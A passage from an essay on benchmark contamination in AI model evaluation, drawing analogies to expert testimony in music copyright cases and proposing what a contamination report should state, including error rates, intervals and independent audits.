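An 89% chance of recall doesn't show how many points the recall added, since the model may have been able to solve the item anyway. But the number of exposed items limits how much their leaked answers can inflate the score. If only 20 of 1,000 items are exposed, those answers can add at most 2 percentage points, so a developer or critic arguing over them is arguing about a small part of the score. This limit doesn't hold when exposure also helps the model with other items in the same benchmark, as it did on the MuSR mysteries.

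### Experts for each side, and an expert for the court

Most people who read a benchmark score can't run these checks themselves. They have to believe either a developer who says the test was clean or a critic who says it wasn't, much as jurors have to choose between two musicologists.

Edward Lee and Andrew Moshirnia simulated a music copyright trial for *Do Experts Matter?* to study how musicologists' testimony affects jurors. When each side presented its own musicologist, the experts had little to no effect on the participants. A court-appointed musicologist had a significant effect on participants without musical training or knowledge. In an earlier experiment, *Competition in the Courtroom*, Boudreau and McCubbins (2009) similarly found that hearing competing experts did not by itself enable unsophisticated participants to act like sophisticated ones.

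Lee and Moshirnia suggest that courts could appoint more experts of their own, screen testimony more strictly, or even stop admitting musicologists. They also worry that a little-known musician may be unable to pay for an expert.

The result shows whom jurors listen to, but not whether that expert is right. A court-appointed musicologist knows no more about base rates than the parties' experts do, and untrained jurors may be the least able to notice a mistake. A neutral auditor of AI models would pose the same problem. People are more willing to believe an independent report, so the auditor's methods need at least as much checking as anyone else's.

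Courts have recently shown what that checking can look like. The Cuban-American flutist Rene Lorente claimed that "Don't Be Shy", a 2021 song by Tiësto and Karol G, copied his "Algo Diferente". His expert was Richie Viera, a former record company executive with decades in Latin music and the witness who claimed a "unique perception". Asked how he judged originality without searching for earlier songs, Viera answered, "I use my instinct." According to Expert Witness Profiler, Lorente himself had supplied the transcriptions in Viera's report.

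Pryor Cashman, the defendants' law firm, reports that Cecilia Altonaga, a federal judge in Florida, excluded Viera's testimony and dismissed the suit on July 9, 2025. *Judge Dismisses $50M Lawsuit Over Karol G and Tiësto Hit* (Curcio, 2025) reports that Viera had misidentified chords and keys in both songs. The evidence of access was also poor, since by mid-2022 people had viewed Lorente's song only 670 times on YouTube and streamed it fewer than 3,000 times on Spotify.

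Viera's long experience didn't help, because nobody could test or repeat what he had done. The judge in a suit over Mariah Carey's "All I Want for Christmas Is You" likewise excluded both of the plaintiffs' expert reports as unreliable. The defence had done the search that Viera skipped, and its literary expert found 12 works from before 1989 that used the title phrase or a slight variation, according to CLL's *District Court Rules Mariah Carey Did Not Infringe Holiday Hit*.

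An AI company that writes "we found no significant contamination" without describing its search asks readers to rely on its experience, as Viera did, but no judge decides whether the statement can appear in a model's launch announcement.

### Developers who audit themselves and each other

Only the developer can search closed training data, and it also has the most to lose if it finds evidence of memorization. A rival is more willing to look, but it can only test the model from outside, and it benefits from a bad result.

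When OpenAI audited SWE-bench Verified, a version of SWE-bench it had created in 2024, it found contamination in its own model as well as its rivals'. It then stopped publishing its scores on the test and asked other developers to stop too. The finding against its own model makes the report more believable than if it had found fault only with rivals. But OpenAI chose the procedure, the examples and the models. It left out models that reason at length before answering, and acknowledges that the models it tested probably differ from those in capability. It also says it found evidence that models were more likely to solve problems they had been trained on, but gives no figure.

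When training data is open, outsiders can check it without permission and don't have to trust anyone else's choices. Readers of the Soofi S data found the leaked questions in it, and Spiesberger and colleagues could search Olmo 3's data for the kind of duplicate that the developers' filter had missed.

*Language model developers should report train-test overlap* asks developers to publish either their training data or overlap statistics for every public test on which they report a score, and compares this to the expectation that statisticians publish confidence intervals. Of the 9 developers that met this standard, 4 had released their training data and 5 had published an analysis. Three of the 9 met the standard only after the researchers contacted them. The researchers also tried to get developers to use one shared procedure. Writer, Meta and Cohere showed interest, but few others did,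 which the researchers attributed to a lack of incentives.

They deliberately set a low standard, checking only whether a developer had published a clear analysis, not its quality. GPT-4 met that standard, yet the same researchers cite it as a cautionary example. OpenAI had reported no contamination on problems from the programming site Codeforces, but someone later found that the model solved ten out of ten problems from before 2021 and none of the recent ones they tried. The sample is small, but a difference in difficulty would hardly explain the whole gap.

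For closed models, the closest equivalent to a court-appointed expert would be an outside auditor with confidential access to the training data. The auditor could run the search that only the developer can run now, and would have no product to sell. It would have to publish its error rates. Someone other than the developer should choose the auditor and decide what it searches, because an auditor chosen by the developer would be more like an expert hired by one side.

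### Keeping the test private

A test's designers can keep its questions secret instead of proving that nobody trained on them. OpenAI now recommends this approach and points to GDPval, for which professionals write the tasks privately and trained reviewers grade the answers.

When a test is secret, outsiders have to trust whoever holds it instead of the developer, because they can't check whether the questions are fair or the reference answers correct. OpenAI's engineers found the flawed tasks in SWE-bench Verified because they could read them. People might go on using a secret test with as many flaws to rank models for years. A test can also become less secret with use, because an evaluator has to send the questions to a closed model to test it, and the developer may store them and train later models on them.

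In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) studied 60 benchmarks and found high or very high *saturation* in 29, meaning that those tests could no longer distinguish the best models. They report that hiding test data did not protect benchmarks from saturation, as private and public tests were about equally saturated.

This result is weak evidence against private tests. Only 4 of the 60 benchmarks were private. If two of those four were saturated, the 95% interval for the share of private benchmarks that are saturated would run from about 7% to 93%. The researchers say they reject the hypothesis that public benchmarks saturate faster, but four private benchmarks are too few to reject it. They also compared benchmarks at one point in time, so they did not measure how fast any saturated.

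Their measure has a peculiarity too. It compares the gap between the best and the fifth-best model with the standard error of that gap:

$$S = e^{-R^2}, \qquad R = \frac{s_1 - s_5}{\text{standard error}}.$$

S is close to 1 when the gap is small compared with its standard error. To keep very large benchmarks from dominating, the researchers calculate the standard error as if a test had only the square root of its number of items, so a test with 1,000 items counts as having about 32. If the best model scores 90% on that test and the fifth scores 85%, S is 0.695, just below the researchers' 0.7 threshold for high saturation. With the ordinary standard error, S would be almost zero. When the researchers used the full number of items, the ranking of the benchmarks stayed similar, but only 18.3% kept the same label.

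Saturation is different from contamination. Models can reach the top of a secret test because they have become good at what it measures, and Akhtar and colleagues acknowledge that saturation can be a sign of real mastery. Even if a private test completely prevents leaked answers from raising scores, as intended, it can stop being useful once every leading model passes it.

Publishing a random part of a test and hiding the rest gives most of the benefits of publishing it all and of hiding it all. Outsiders can check the public part for errors, and the hidden part shows how well a model does on questions it hasn't seen. Because the split is random, the two parts differ in difficulty only by chance, so the difference in scores estimates how inflated the public score is. With 1,000 items in each part and a model that scores about 70%, chance can shift that difference by 4 points either way. The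 difference also leaves out any inflation that carries over to the hidden items.

### What a contamination report should state

A useful report gives readers enough information to redo the reasoning with their own assumptions. The table shows what I want a report to include, filled in for an imaginary model and the 1,000-item benchmark with 67 flags.

| What to state | Example |
|---|---|
| Model and test | The released model; all 1,000 items; the exact prompt |
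| Data searched | All post-training data and a random 10% of the pretraining data |
| Matching rule | Longest shared run of tokens, with the threshold fixed in advance |
| Flagged items | 67, with a published list |
| Error rates | Found 90% of planted word-for-word copies; flagged 5% of 2,000 new items |
| Items probably exposed | About 20 in the data searched (almost none to 40) |
| Scores | 80.0% on all items, 79.5% on the 933 unflagged ones |
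| Estimated inflation | 0.5 points (−0.1 to 1.0), if flagged items are as hard as the rest |
| Not checked | Reworded and translated copies; 90% of the pretraining data |
| Who did the work | The developer's own staff; an outside group reran the search |

Most of the 67 flags are probably wrong, but the inflation estimate can still be valid. Clean items that the search flags by mistake add noise to the comparison, and they bias it only if they are easier or harder than the others. The list of flagged items is much less reliable than the estimate for the whole benchmark, so a single item on the list is not proof that a model cheated.

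The developer should choose the matching rule before seeing any scores, just as Begault and colleagues want musicologists to choose their points of comparison in advance. Courts partly enforce this discipline through deadlines. Loeb & Loeb reports that the judge in the reggaeton case excluded a rebuttal by Paul Geluso, who had analysed the audio files to support a new theory that should have been disclosed earlier. The developer should also report the results under other reasonable thresholds, as Anthropic did for Claude Mythos Preview, and any result that makes the model look worse.

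Intervals matter because small differences between models often decide which developer can claim first place. Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) note in *EvalSafetyGap* that only 16% of the benchmark articles reviewed by Bean and colleagues used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Their own survey separates a study's measurements, the inferences its authors drew from them, and the claims the survey uses the study to support. A contamination report should make the same distinctions. "We found 67 matches" is a measurement, "about 20 items were exposed" is an inference that depends on the error rates, and "the score is inflated by half a point" also depends on an assumption about difficulty. If the developer has no good way to estimate inflation, it should say that it found exposure but did not measure the effect.

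The report should also separately count answers the model found on the web during the test, and name anyone with a stake in the result, such as the consortium member that tested Soofi S.

A negative result needs as much explanation as a positive one. McBrearty (2026) points out in *The Reggaeton Case Survives Again, And Nothing About It Got Better* that a search for prior art can come back empty even when earlier songs exist. Similarly, if the training data held one reworded duplicate for each of 20 test items, a search as good as the best single filter that Spiesberger and colleagues tried on CodeForces would still miss all 20 about a quarter of the time.
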